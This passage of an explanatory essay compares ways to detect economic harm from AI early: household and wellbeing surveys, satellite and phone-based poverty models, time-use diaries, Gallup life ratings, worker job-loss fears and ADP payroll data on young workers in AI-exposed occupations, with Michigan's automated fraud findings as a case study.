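Kovesdi and Alkire would like surveys for these indexes every one or two years. Governments can ask about hardship far more often, as they have shown in emergencies. In April 2020 Nigeria's statistical office and the World Bank began telephoning about 1,950 households each month. They had interviewed these households in person before the pandemic, so they could see what had changed. In the first round, 42 percent of respondents who had been working before the outbreak were no longer working. The calls left out households without a phone, which tend to be poorer, and interviewers can't measure a child's height and weight by phone. But the survey produced figures within weeks, while the global index took years to do so for Nigeria.

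In April 2020 the US Census Bureau also launched a similar survey online, the Household Pulse Survey. It asked people whether they had lost income, gone short of food or fallen behind on rent, and the first results came out about a month later. The survey could also detect improvements quickly. Using answers collected up to early August 2021, researchers led by Paul Shafer found that the share of households with children reporting too little food fell by about a quarter, relative to households without children, after the government sent families the first monthly child tax credit in July. But the payments reached tens of millions of families on a known date, and harm from AI is unlikely to be as large or to have such a clear start date.

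Fewer than one in ten of the people invited to take the survey usually answered. Valerie Bradley and colleagues found that its estimates of Covid vaccination in spring 2021 were 14 percentage points higher than official counts, despite about 75,000 responses in each round. The people who answered differed from those who didn't, and a bigger sample would not have fixed that. The survey could still show whether hardship was rising if the difference stayed constant, but it grew over time, which could create a false trend or hide a real one. In January 2025 the Bureau replaced the survey with one that uses a standing panel, so it can question the same people again. That would suit a search for AI harm better, provided the panel includes enough people in jobs exposed to AI.

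### Predicting poverty from satellites and phones

Some researchers use satellite images or phone records to estimate wealth in places that surveys haven't covered. They first train a model on places where a survey has measured wealth. Christopher Yeh and colleagues (2020) did this for about 20,000 African villages. In countries left out of the training, their model explained 70 percent of the variation in wealth between villages. Early warning depends on measuring change over time, which the model did less well. It explained at most half of the variation in how much districts' wealth had changed.

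A trial in Togo is more discouraging. During the pandemic the government used phone records to choose poor people for emergency cash payments, and Emily Aiken and colleagues found that this reached more of the poorest than choosing whole districts would have. The same research group then ran a randomised trial of the payments, in which surveys showed that recipients had better food security and mental health. Wellbeing estimates based on phone records did not show this improvement, although similar models had been good at telling richer people from poorer ones. If a model can't detect the effect of a cash payment, it probably can't detect a loss of similar size.

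These models are trained on past signs of poverty, such as thatched roofs, unpaved roads or very small phone top-ups. A translator who loses her work to AI still lives in the same building, and she may make more calls than usual while she looks for a job. AI could also change how everybody uses a phone. If people with good incomes began asking a chatbot instead of ringing a friend, a model trained on older records might classify them as poorer than they are. Researchers can retrain a model, but only with a new survey of the people now in trouble.

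### Whether an index would have caught Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefits. It ran on fixed rules, unlike today's AI models. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer, the system could issue a fraud finding without human review. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and found that 93 percent were wrong.

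The global index would have recorded almost none of this, since a family can lose its tax refund and still have electricity and a flush toilet. The Census Bureau's index did not exist yet, but its rules would also have missed much of the harm. Its income test compares earnings before deductions with the official poverty line, so money taken from a worker's wages would still have counted as her income. The index might have included families who became overcrowded after moving in with relatives, but the wrongly accused, about 21,000 people, were only 0.2 percent of Michigan's population. By the time the American Community Survey's 2014 results came out in September 2015, claimants had sued and the state was ending the automatic findings.

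A monthly survey that asked whether an agency had demanded money back might have found some of the victims, but they made up 0.2 percent of the state's population, so a sample of 5,000 would have included about ten. Counting successful appeals would have helped more, but many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed. The quickest and cheapest check would have been for a caseworker to review 50 of the automatic findings, chosen at random, and about 46 of them would have been wrong.

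## The case for tracking how people spend their time

Anyone who contested a false fraud finding in Michigan had to spend hours on letters, phone calls and hearings. A diary of the person's day would include those hours, which don't appear on bank statements and have no indicator in the deprivation indexes.

Everyone gets 24 hours a day. Coyle and Nakamura (2022), in *Time Use, Productivity, and Household-centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy*, call time "the only resource in truly fixed supply". An extra hour of work has to come out of sleep, leisure, care or something else, and a full record of the day shows which. Unlike a dollar, an hour needs no adjustment for inflation. Measuring in hours also puts rich and poor on the same footing, whereas the rich can offer more when researchers ask what people would pay for a service.

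Tracking time can also reveal harm that prices don't reflect. Coyle and Nakamura point out that companies sometimes automate a service by handing the work to their customers, who then scan their own shopping or navigate a phone menu. If an insurer replaced its helpline with a chatbot and the average query took 40 minutes instead of 10, premiums might stay the same while callers lost an average of half an hour. GDP doesn't measure that lost time. It also doesn't measure the time automation can save customers, as online banking did by sparing people the queue.

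*National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) proposes that statisticians record how people feel during each activity as well as what they do. Otherwise researchers have to decide which activities are pleasant, and they may get it wrong, since some people enjoy cooking and some leisure is dull. The paper presents these accounts as a complement to national income figures, not a replacement.

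### How a time diary works

Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey, the main US source of time-use data, telephone one person aged 15 or over in each chosen household once and ask how they spent the previous day. They ask how long each activity lasted and, for most activities, where the person was and who else was there. Coders then sort the answers into more than 400 types of activity. If someone did two things at once, the survey records only the main one, unless the other was looking after a child. For example, if someone asked a chatbot for recipes while cooking, the survey would record only the cooking.

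The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is based on about 6,100 interviews, down from around 13,000 a year between 2004 and 2010. Half of the sample is assigned to report on a Saturday or Sunday, when only 30 percent of employed people work, so those diaries provide little information about lost paid hours. Because each person describes a single day, the survey can be used to track changes in averages but not in individual lives.

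The Bureau released the 2025 results on 25 June 2026, so a job lost in January 2025 took almost 18 months to appear in the data, slightly less time than in the spending surveys. The survey has no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025 because of the government shutdown. The Bureau warns that the survey's employment figures have "a substantial lag" and are not meant for following current employment trends.

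### Faster records of time

Much of this delay comes from publishing once a year. During the first Covid lockdown, Britain's Office for National Statistics collected diaries online and published results about a month later. Phones can also prompt people at random moments to say what they are doing, so they don't have to remember it later, although it is hard to get a large sample of people to do this.

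Surveys can also ask directly about AI instead of using time diaries. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* combines nine online surveys with more than 40,000 US respondents in total. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of employed respondents used generative AI for work. Workers as a whole spent 5.3 percent of their work hours using it and saved 2.1 percent. In a 40-hour week, that is about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved per worker, including those who don't use AI. If users work the same hours as other people, they save about two hours a week on average. The time figures are workers' own estimates, and few know exactly how long a task would have taken without AI.

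Device logs don't depend on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used timestamps to study software developers at one company. After they adopted AI, their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes. But these figures overstate any increase in working time, because every extra piece of code leaves a timestamp. A developer who spends five minutes approving an AI's changes on a Sunday now appears to have worked that day, even if they used to spend Sunday afternoons thinking about a problem without leaving any record.

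### Where lost work hours went in the Great Recession

Time diaries have already recorded one large loss of work. In *Time Use During the Great Recession*, Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013) used the American survey from 2003 to 2010 to measure how people spent the hours they no longer worked. About 50 percent went to leisure, mostly sleep and television. About 30 percent went to home production, which is unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and repairs. Job search took between 2 and 6 percent, and people also spent more time on child care, education and their health.

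These shares come from measuring how much more each other activity rose in states where paid work fell further. An earlier version of the paper, *Time Use During Recessions* (2011), shows why a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Leisure had been growing and housework shrinking since the 1960s, so part of the change would have happened without a recession. Ignoring those trends would suggest that about 80 percent of the lost hours went to leisure and almost none to home production. Anyone using diaries to look for harm from AI would need a comparison like the one between states, perhaps between places or occupations with more and less exposure to AI.

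The home-production share affects how we should interpret the spending data. A family that cooks instead of eating out spends less but still eats, so the fall in spending overstates how much less it eats. The time diary records the extra hours the family spends cooking.

Job search takes up such a small share of time that it would be hard to use it to spot displaced workers early. The Bureau's main tables make this harder because they put job search under "working and work-related activities". If a graduate with no job spent six hours sending out applications, those hours would be counted under the same heading as paid work.

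### Longer days in exposed jobs

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the same American diaries and linked AI to longer working hours, although AI might be expected to shorten them. The study ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks, and compared 2023 with 2022, before most people had used ChatGPT. It excluded the technology sector and adjusted for workers' characteristics, their occupations, and each year's changes in their state and industry. Workers three-quarters of the way up the ranking gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, relative to those a quarter of the way up.

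That is a very large effect for ChatGPT's first year, nearly twice the time the average full-time worker spent using AI in August 2026, according to Harvard's figures. People in exposed jobs use AI more than average, and AI could lengthen their workday in other ways, such as by raising managers' expectations. But office work was also changing for other reasons in 2023, including the return to offices after the pandemic, and the comparison may partly reflect those changes.

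Jiang and colleagues also studied the whole period from 2004 to 2023, using a broader score based on AI patents. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 when they looked only at changes within occupations. The smaller figure is easier to believe because it can't simply reflect exposed jobs always having had longer hours. The lost leisure was mostly time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

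Other studies disagree about what happens to the time AI saves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey study, found that AI let users increase the share of working time spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. At a 200-person US technology company, two Berkeley researchers saw saved time turn into more work. Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school reports that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked into more hours of the day, often without being asked. Both could be true, since workers with a fixed quota can rest once they meet it, while workers with an endless list of projects start the next one. A time diary would probably miss this leisure, because few people tell an interviewer that they spent half an hour of the working day on their phone.

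### What AI does to time at home

People also use AI for chores, homework and paperwork. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They sorted websites into those used for leisure, such as games and video, and those used for productive tasks, such as education, shopping and looking for a job.

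The researchers estimated the effect of adopting ChatGPT using each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that already spent much of their time on sites whose work a chatbot could do were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers used this difference to separate the effect of adoption from the effects of events such as a job loss. A person who has just lost a job might start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also have more time for videos, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would wrongly attribute the extra video time to ChatGPT.

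Adopting ChatGPT increased total browsing time and raised the share spent on leisure by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive tasks, including time in ChatGPT itself, stayed the same. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert explains that the researchers interpret this as a gain in efficiency because people who spend more time online normally spend some of the extra time on productive tasks. If their productive time doesn't grow, they are probably finishing those tasks faster. Using a model, the researchers estimate that efficiency rose by 76 to 176 percent.

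The evidence for the direction of the effect is more convincing than the evidence for its size. The estimates imply that leisure browsing more than quadrupled, but they depend heavily on a small difference, since households with markedly higher exposure were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. The data also leave out phones and everything people do offline, so a family that moved its evening viewing from the television to a laptop would appear to have gained leisure even if its total leisure had not changed. The researchers also could not see how well people did the tasks. A pupil who finishes an essay in half the time may have become more efficient or may have learned less.

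### When the same change can be a gain or a loss

The main weakness of time-use data is that more leisure can be good or bad. A government that treated every extra hour of leisure as a gain would have recorded an improvement during the Great Recession. Coyle and Nakamura suggest that less time at work makes people better off only if their income stays the same. They describe unemployment as forced leisure, which people enjoy less because they can no longer afford what they used to do in their free time.

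Views of shorter hours also depend on the job. In *AI in the Workplace* (2026), a small interview study, healthcare workers reported working 50 to 75 hours a week, and five of them expected AI to reduce their hours. A worker in another group also expected shorter hours but feared lower pay as a result. If both predictions came true, a time diary would show all of them working fewer hours.

Longer hours are just as ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues found that hourly pay was higher in jobs that AI complements, so some people may have worked more because it paid better. But job satisfaction fell because work-life balance got worse, and hours rose most where a few employers dominated local hiring, which suggests that many workers had little choice.

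A few extra questions would help to tell these cases apart.

| Change in the diary | Possible gain | Possible loss | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer paid hours | A shorter week on the same pay | Lost shifts or a lost job | Did you want fewer hours, and did your pay fall? |
| More paid hours | Overtime the worker wanted | A heavier workload | Could you have refused? |
| More unpaid paperwork | A chatbot replaces a costly adviser | A company or agency has closed its helpline | Would you rather have had someone do this for you? |
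| The same hours | AI takes over the dull tasks | AI leaves only the hard ones | How did you feel while you were working? |

National time accounting helps most with the last row. Krueger and colleagues propose the U-index, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. A call-centre worker who is awake for 16 hours and feels mostly stressed for two of her eight hours at work and one hour at home has a U-index of 3/16, or about 19 percent. If software takes the easy calls and she is now stressed for five hours at work, her U-index doubles to 6/16, or about 38 percent, although she still works eight hours.

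People seem able to remember a day later how they felt during an activity. Krueger and colleagues describe a survey in which 909 working women in Texas reconstructed the previous day and rated how they had felt in each part of it. Their tiredness was lowest around noon, a pattern that most people would not guess but that also appears when researchers prompt people in real time. A shorter telephone version asks about three randomly chosen 15-minute periods. The American Time Use Survey has included similar questions in some years, most recently in 2021, so it could feasibly add them again.

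Questions about feelings would not be enough on their own. A laid-off clerk may enjoy an afternoon of television and still think her life has got much worse, which only a general question about her life would reveal. Whether she wanted the time off and what happened to her pay matter more. The American survey is weak on pay because it updates earnings for only about 40 percent of employees. For the rest, it uses earnings reported in an interview two to five months earlier, so it could record a shorter week but miss the resulting pay cut.

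## The case for asking people how their lives are going

An illustrator whose employer now pays her to correct AI-made pictures may earn the same salary for the same hours as before. Her spending, deprivation score and time diary would all look normal. But if someone asked how her life was going, she might say it had got much worse.

Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve's textbook *Wellbeing* (2023) argues that governments should judge policies by their effect on how people feel about their own lives. On this view, income and health matter because of what they do for wellbeing, and people know more about their own lives than a statistician does. Asking people how their lives are going is useful for detecting harm from AI because nobody has to guess in advance what form the harm will take, whereas a deprivation index can record only the harms its designers thought to include.

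People's answers also reflect harms of unemployment other than lost income. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, Deaton (2012) compared people of similar age, income and marital status. The unemployed placed themselves about 0.8 of a step lower on the life-evaluation ladder than full-time employees did. He estimated that making up the difference would take more than six times the income, or over $24,000 a month for a household on $4,000. That estimate is probably too high, since poor health and low spirits can lower people's ratings and also keep them out of work. But if AI took over many jobs and governments replaced all the lost pay, spending might not fall, and asking people how their lives are going would be one of the few ways to learn whether they were worse off.

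### Three kinds of question

In the 1960s, the psychologist Hadley Cantril devised the ladder question, which has steps from zero to ten. For a life-satisfaction question, people rate how satisfied they are with their life overall, often on the same scale. To measure affect, the polling company Gallup asks people whether they felt a lot of worry, stress or enjoyment the day before.

Deaton found that Americans felt better at weekends, but their average position on the ladder hardly changed across the week. The ladder is therefore better for detecting a lasting change, such as a stalled career, and affect questions are better for detecting a job that has become more stressful.

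Some researchers doubt that the ladder measures wellbeing as a whole. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* argues that the image of a ladder leads people to think about money and status. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) found that life satisfaction correlates more strongly than the ladder with flourishing, a broader idea that also covers things like health, purpose and relationships (*Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*). A question that makes people think about money is a reasonable choice for detecting economic harm, but a question about satisfaction might better detect the illustrator's loss of pride in her work.

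Gallup also asks people which step they expect to stand on in about five years. It classes them as "thriving" if they put their present life at 7 or higher and their future life at 8 or higher. This rule makes results easy to report but discards a lot of information. A paralegal who answers 7 and 8 is no longer counted as thriving if she reads about AI and lowers her expected future to 7, even if nothing else in her life has changed. A clerk whose present rating drops from 6 to 3 after he loses his job has no effect on the thriving rate, because he wasn't counted as thriving before. The two ratings are therefore better than the thriving rate for detecting harm from AI.

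### What a daily poll recorded in the financial crisis

On 2 January 2008 Gallup began telephoning 1,000 randomly chosen American adults every day to ask about their lives and feelings. By the end of 2010 it had done about a million interviews. The financial crisis happened during this period, so Deaton could use the interviews to follow the nation's wellbeing through it almost day by day.

Life evaluation fell sharply in the autumn of 2008, around the time the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Worry and stress rose and peaked around the stock market's low in March 2009. Unemployment had risen only slightly by the autumn, rose fastest between November and March, and peaked at 10.6 percent in January 2010. People's satisfaction with their standard of living began falling before unemployment rose steeply. It fell about twice as much in households with less than $4,000 a month as in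 richer ones.

This is good evidence that wellbeing questions can give early warning. But the answers also improved long before the job market did. Worry and stress had nearly returned to their old levels by mid-2010. By December 2010 the average position on the ladder was 6.99, close to the 7.07 of January 2008, although unemployment was about twice as high.

The ladder followed the stock market much more closely than it followed unemployment. Most Americans owned no shares, even through a pension fund, so their own investments can't explain this. Deaton thinks people and markets were probably reacting to the same news about the future. He concludes that the answers measured short-term fear or hope better than they measured current hardship, though he allows that the link with share prices may have been peculiar to that recession. If the link holds more generally, an AI boom that raised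 share prices could lift the national average while clerks were losing their jobs.

A second difficulty is that unemployment directly affects few people, even in a deep recession. A rise of five percentage points in the unemployment rate lowers the average ladder score by about 0.04, since one person in twenty drops by 0.8. A 5 percent fall in income lowers it by another 0.02. The combined fall of 0.06 is slightly less than the standard error of one day's average from 1,000 interviews, so a single day's poll could easily miss it. Deaton could just about detect a change of that size with 30,000 interviews a month. If AI put 1 percent of adults out of work, the average would fall by only about 0.008. The larger fall in 2008 came from fear, which affected far more people than unemployment did.

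### How political questions lowered the scores

Gallup's original figures, however, showed that Americans' ratings of their lives had more than recovered by the spring of 2009, after a jump on 6 April. Deaton calculated that GDP per person would have had to more than double to produce a jump that large. Nothing in that day's news seems to explain it.

The cause was a change to the questionnaire. Because 2008 was an election year, Gallup had been opening its interviews with questions about politics, and the ladder question came straight afterwards. From 6 January 2009 it randomly assigned half the respondents to get political questions first and half to get none. Those asked about politics placed themselves about 0.6 of a step lower on the ladder. This was nearly as large as the gap between unemployed people and full-time employees, so three-quarters of the population would have had to lose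 their jobs to lower the average as much.

On 6 April Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking people whether they were satisfied with their personal life. It was meant to turn their thoughts back to themselves, and it cut the difference to less than 0.1. The difference disappeared in August, when Gallup stopped asking whether people were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, later found that a question about the country's direction lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction.

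Gallup then had to correct the 2008 figures. Its analysts, working with Deaton, used data from people who had answered no political questions to see how answers to the ladder question were related to answers to two later questions about living standards. They used this relationship to estimate how the 2008 respondents would have answered the ladder question if they had not been asked about politics. Gallup reports that the correction raised the 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of people thriving from 45.1 to 48.9 percent. In Deaton's corrected series, Americans had still not quite recovered by the end of 2010.

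Researchers could easily make the same mistake in a survey about AI. If interviewers asked people whether AI might take their job before asking about their lives, the first question could itself cause the fall in scores that the survey was meant to detect. The ladder question should therefore come first, and anyone who changes the questionnaire should keep the old version for a random half of the sample. A government or firm that wants a better score could also easily get one by changing the questions that come before the ladder question.

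### What Gallup has found since 2024

Gallup's *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low* reports that 48.0 percent of American adults were thriving in the last quarter of 2025, the sixth-lowest of 176 readings since 2008. The five lower readings came from the last three months of 2008 and from April 2020. Over all of 2025, 59.2 percent of people expected a high-quality life in five years, the lowest share since Gallup began asking. These figures come from quarterly surveys with 22,125 interviews that year, fewer than the old daily poll completed in a month.

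Most of the fall in optimism happened between 2021 and 2023, when prices were rising quickly and few workplaces used generative AI, so AI can't explain that part. Politics explains some of the rest. Gallup's *Americans' Life Ratings Slump to Five-Year Low* compares the third quarter of 2024 with early 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Among Democrats, the share who were thriving fell from 57.1 to 46.1 percent, while among Republicans it rose by nearly five points. If AI-exposed occupations employ more Democrats than other occupations do, a change of president could look like harm from AI, so an analyst would have to compare exposed and unexposed workers within each party.

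People's ratings of their present and future lives can move in opposite directions, which helps separate current trouble from fear about the future. During the first year of the pandemic, Gallup found that ratings of present life dropped sharply while expectations for the future improved a little. Between the third quarter of 2024 and early 2025, expectations fell more than twice as much as ratings of the present, which suggests that the recent decline so far reflects lost hope more than worse lives.

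Newer figures are available by age group, though apparently there is no national thriving rate for late 2026. *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010* (Witters, 2026) reports that the thriving rate among adults under 30 was 20 points below its 2010 high. *Fewer young Americans are ‘thriving,’ poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) puts that rate at 44 percent, and the rate among people aged 30 to 44 at 45 percent, the lowest on record for that group. *Declining Life Satisfaction and Happiness Among Young Adults in Six English-speaking Countries* finds that young people's wellbeing has been falling for about a decade. Much of the decline therefore came before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it, though AI does seem to be slowing the hiring of young workers.

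A change in graduates' views of the job market is more suggestive. Fioroni reports in *U.S. Worker Thriving Declines as Job Market Pessimism Grows* that only 19 percent of workers with degrees thought late 2025 was a good time to find a quality job, compared with 35 percent of those without. Until 2024, graduates had been slightly more optimistic than other workers. We would expect this reversal if AI were reducing demand for office workers, but also if white-collar hiring had slowed for ordinary reasons.

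The same survey shows that wellbeing questions can detect harm to a fairly small group. The share of federal employees who were thriving fell from an average of 60 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025, a 12-point drop that was twice as large as the one among workers in general. The steepest decline came in 2025, when the Trump administration was making deep cuts to the federal workforce, and Fioroni found declines among supporters of all parties. Federal employees are only about 2 percent of American workers, so their unhappiness would hardly affect the national average. Gallup could detect it because it knew which respondents worked for the government. A survey that recorded occupations in enough detail might do the same for translators or claims clerks, though many such groups are smaller still.

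### How many workers expect to lose their jobs to AI

Surveys can also ask people what they expect AI to do to them. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, the workers estimated a 20 percent chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years.

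A minority with very high answers pulled the average up to one in five, so it doesn't represent the typical worker's view. Among people who did not use AI at work, 53 percent put the risk below 5 percent, as did 40 percent of those who did. The wording may also have raised the average, because people tend to rate a danger as more likely when a question names it than when it is one of many things that could go wrong.

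People who knew the technology well were more fearful. Workers who used AI in their jobs put the risk at 25 percent on average, compared with 18 percent for other workers. Among users in the same broad type of occupation, those who used AI ten more hours a week put the risk 3.2 percentage points higher on average. People who used AI for programming or technology design were more worried than those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that a programmer who watches AI write working code learns that it can do a central part of the job, while someone who uses it to draft emails mostly learns that it saves time.

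The researchers then checked whether occupations more exposed to AI had lost jobs since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no statistically significant effect on job advertisements or layoffs. Where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher, advertisements fell 2.7 percent relative to other occupations, but the margin of error included zero and ruled out a fall of more than about 8 percent.

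Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out", which goes further than their data allow. The figures on advertisements end in February 2025 and those on layoffs in late 2025. The survey did not put the question to all workers until March 2026, and their answers concern the period up to March 2028, so the fears could still come true. The layoff estimates also do not rule out a substantial increase. About 1.1 percent of workers became unemployed in a typical month, and that share could have risen by 0.37 percentage points, or about a third, for each ten points of AI use.

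The result changed when the researchers used an exposure score from Anthropic as a robustness check. Job advertisements then fell by a statistically significant 11 percent for each ten points of predicted AI use. The researchers distrust this result because the score relies largely on records of actual AI use, and firms that are already cutting costs may adopt AI faster. Their concern is reasonable, but the change shows again how much the findings depend on the choice of exposure score.

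### Wellbeing in exposed jobs in Germany

Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) tested whether exposure to AI had made German workers less happy. Using a survey that questions the same people every year, they compared workers in more and less exposed occupations between 2000 and 2020. They found no significant harm to wellbeing or mental health when they scored exposure by the tasks in each occupation. Workers' physical health seemed to improve slightly, mainly among those without a degree.

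The three economists found small declines in satisfaction with life and work when they relied on workers' own reports of their contact with AI. A 2023 draft of the study was also more negative, reporting that exposed workers had become less satisfied and more worried about their jobs since 2015.

Following the same people shows whether a particular worker's answers have got worse, which Gallup's changing samples can't show. But these data end two years before ChatGPT was released, when most workplace AI did much narrower tasks. They also come from a country with strong protection against dismissal, so American workers might react differently to the same technology.

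### Whether fear is a forecast, a harm or a false alarm

Workers are fairly good at judging the general risk of losing a job. Hartley and colleagues note that in 2024 Americans put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 percent on average, while the actual rate was about 16 percent. Workers may judge the risk from AI less accurately, because they have years of experience with ordinary layoffs and very little with AI.

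Some evidence suggests that the workers most afraid of losing their jobs are not those most at risk. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports that frequent users of AI are more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their jobs will disappear within five years. Yet Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports Gallup's estimate that technology workers who used AI at least monthly had a 6 percent chance of being laid off, compared with 18 percent for those who used it less. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* adds that the gap was smaller in other industries and that only 660 of the respondents had lost their jobs.

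These findings don't settle whether the fear is justified. A programmer may use AI to keep her job this year and still be right that it will replace her in four years. People may also have used AI less because they were in declining jobs where nobody offered it. Researchers could test the forecasts by checking whether job losses were later greatest among the most fearful workers, or at least in the occupations where fear was greatest. The earliest answers in the survey by Hartley and colleagues date from 2025, so their two-year forecasts can be checked in 2027.

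Fear can be a harm even if what people fear never happens. A designer who sleeps badly for two years because she expects to lose her job has had two bad years, even if she keeps it. Deaton, who is sceptical of using wellbeing data to track the economy, agrees that this kind of worry is real and that policy should take it into account. Hartley and colleagues cite several studies in which workers who expected a layoff adjusted their spending before losing a job, although the Boston Fed paper found that spending did not respond significantly to rising unemployment in people's own occupations. If worried workers don't cut back, spending figures will not show their distress.

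The share of US workers who thought AI or similar technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years rose slowly, from 15 percent in 2025 to 18 percent in February 2026, according to LatestLY's account of a Gallup survey. Retraining and extra benefits are remedies for people who have been laid off, and would do little for worried workers whose jobs are safe. Makridis found that using AI did not increase anxiety among employees whose workplaces had well-structured management, which suggests that clear information from employers may help these workers.

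A government should therefore not treat a rise in fear as a count of displaced workers. If people in jobs exposed to AI become more pessimistic about their lives in five years' time but rate their present lives as before, they are probably afraid of something that hasn't happened yet. If their present ratings fall too, something is more likely to have gone wrong already. This test is imperfect, because in 2008 fear about the future also lowered people's ratings of the present. Asking whether they have recently lost work, pay or responsibilities would help to distinguish fear from harm that has already happened.

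### Whether people get used to hardship

Amartya Sen's main objection to relying on happiness is that people adapt. Someone who has been poor and ill for years may learn to expect little and take pleasure in small things, and so may report being happy. Sen argues that it would be wrong to count such a person's deprivation as small. A laid-off accountant who settles for a badly paid job might likewise, after two years, rate her life as high on the ladder as she did before, although she is still much poorer.

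Deaton accepts that policy should not rest on a measure that people's adaptation to their circumstances distorts, but points out that researchers can check which measures are affected. Average ladder scores were between three and four in Togo, Benin and Chad and about eight in Denmark, so people in very poor countries do not generally say that their lives are going well. Whether people felt happy the day before was much less closely related to national income. Sen's objection therefore applies more to affect questions than to the ladder.

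People also seem to adapt less to unemployment than to many other misfortunes. Andrew Clark and colleagues (2008) followed Germans over twenty years and found that life satisfaction tended to recover after a divorce or the death of a spouse, but found little sign of recovery among men who remained unemployed.

Adaptation matters less for an early warning than for a long-term measure of poverty, because a sudden loss lowers people's ratings before they adapt. The greater danger is that the ratings recover while the harm continues, and officials conclude too soon that it is over. Slow harm is harder to detect. If AI removes a few more entry-level jobs each year, each year's graduates may compare themselves with friends who are also struggling to find work, and their ratings might never fall suddenly.

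## The case for watching payrolls and AI use instead

Employers' payrolls will show whether firms are hiring fewer young people, even if graduates' ratings of their lives never fall suddenly. Employers have to record every hire and payment, so the count is ready by payday and doesn't depend on how anyone feels. A family may not cut its spending or miss the rent until a year after the decision that caused the trouble.

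Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is a prominent advocate of starting with work and AI use. When the lab launched a set of indicators in June, he said that society was "flying blind" and could not safely rely on lagging ones (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The delays in living-standard data support his view. A hardship can take almost two years to appear in official spending figures, and even if agencies published faster, people's savings would hide it for months. Gallup's polls are quicker, but their results reflect people's fears as well as actual harm.

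### What the payroll records show

ADP, the largest US payroll processor, handles pay for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes only firms that appear in every month, because a firm's switch to ADP would otherwise look like a burst of hiring.

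The three economists matched job titles to occupations and ranked the occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take on each task. They then divided the ranking into quintiles. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed quintile, and home health aides are near the bottom of the ranking.

The main finding concerns workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs therefore ended about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). About half of that gap is jobs that disappeared, and the rest is growth that didn't happen.

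Older workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and it grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed quintile. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, includes too few people of each age in each occupation to show such a pattern clearly.

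The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Waiting for unemployment claims to rise would therefore be a mistake.

Pay has given little warning so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay adjusted for inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. If AI weakens workers' bargaining power without putting them out of work, the effect should appear in the pay of people who stay. But base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips, which matter most in some of the highly paid jobs that AI can affect, so these data would miss a firm that cut bonuses instead.

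### What records of AI use add

An exposure score shows whether AI could do a task, but not whether it will replace the worker or help her. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its model Claude, sorted into automation, where a person hands over the whole task, and augmentation, where the person and the model work on it together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these patterns with employment. Where automation was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. Augmentation was not linked to slower growth for young workers, and was linked to slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

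The location of the losses is also consistent with harm from AI. Employment of young people in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce. It fell least in the states where use is just emerging.

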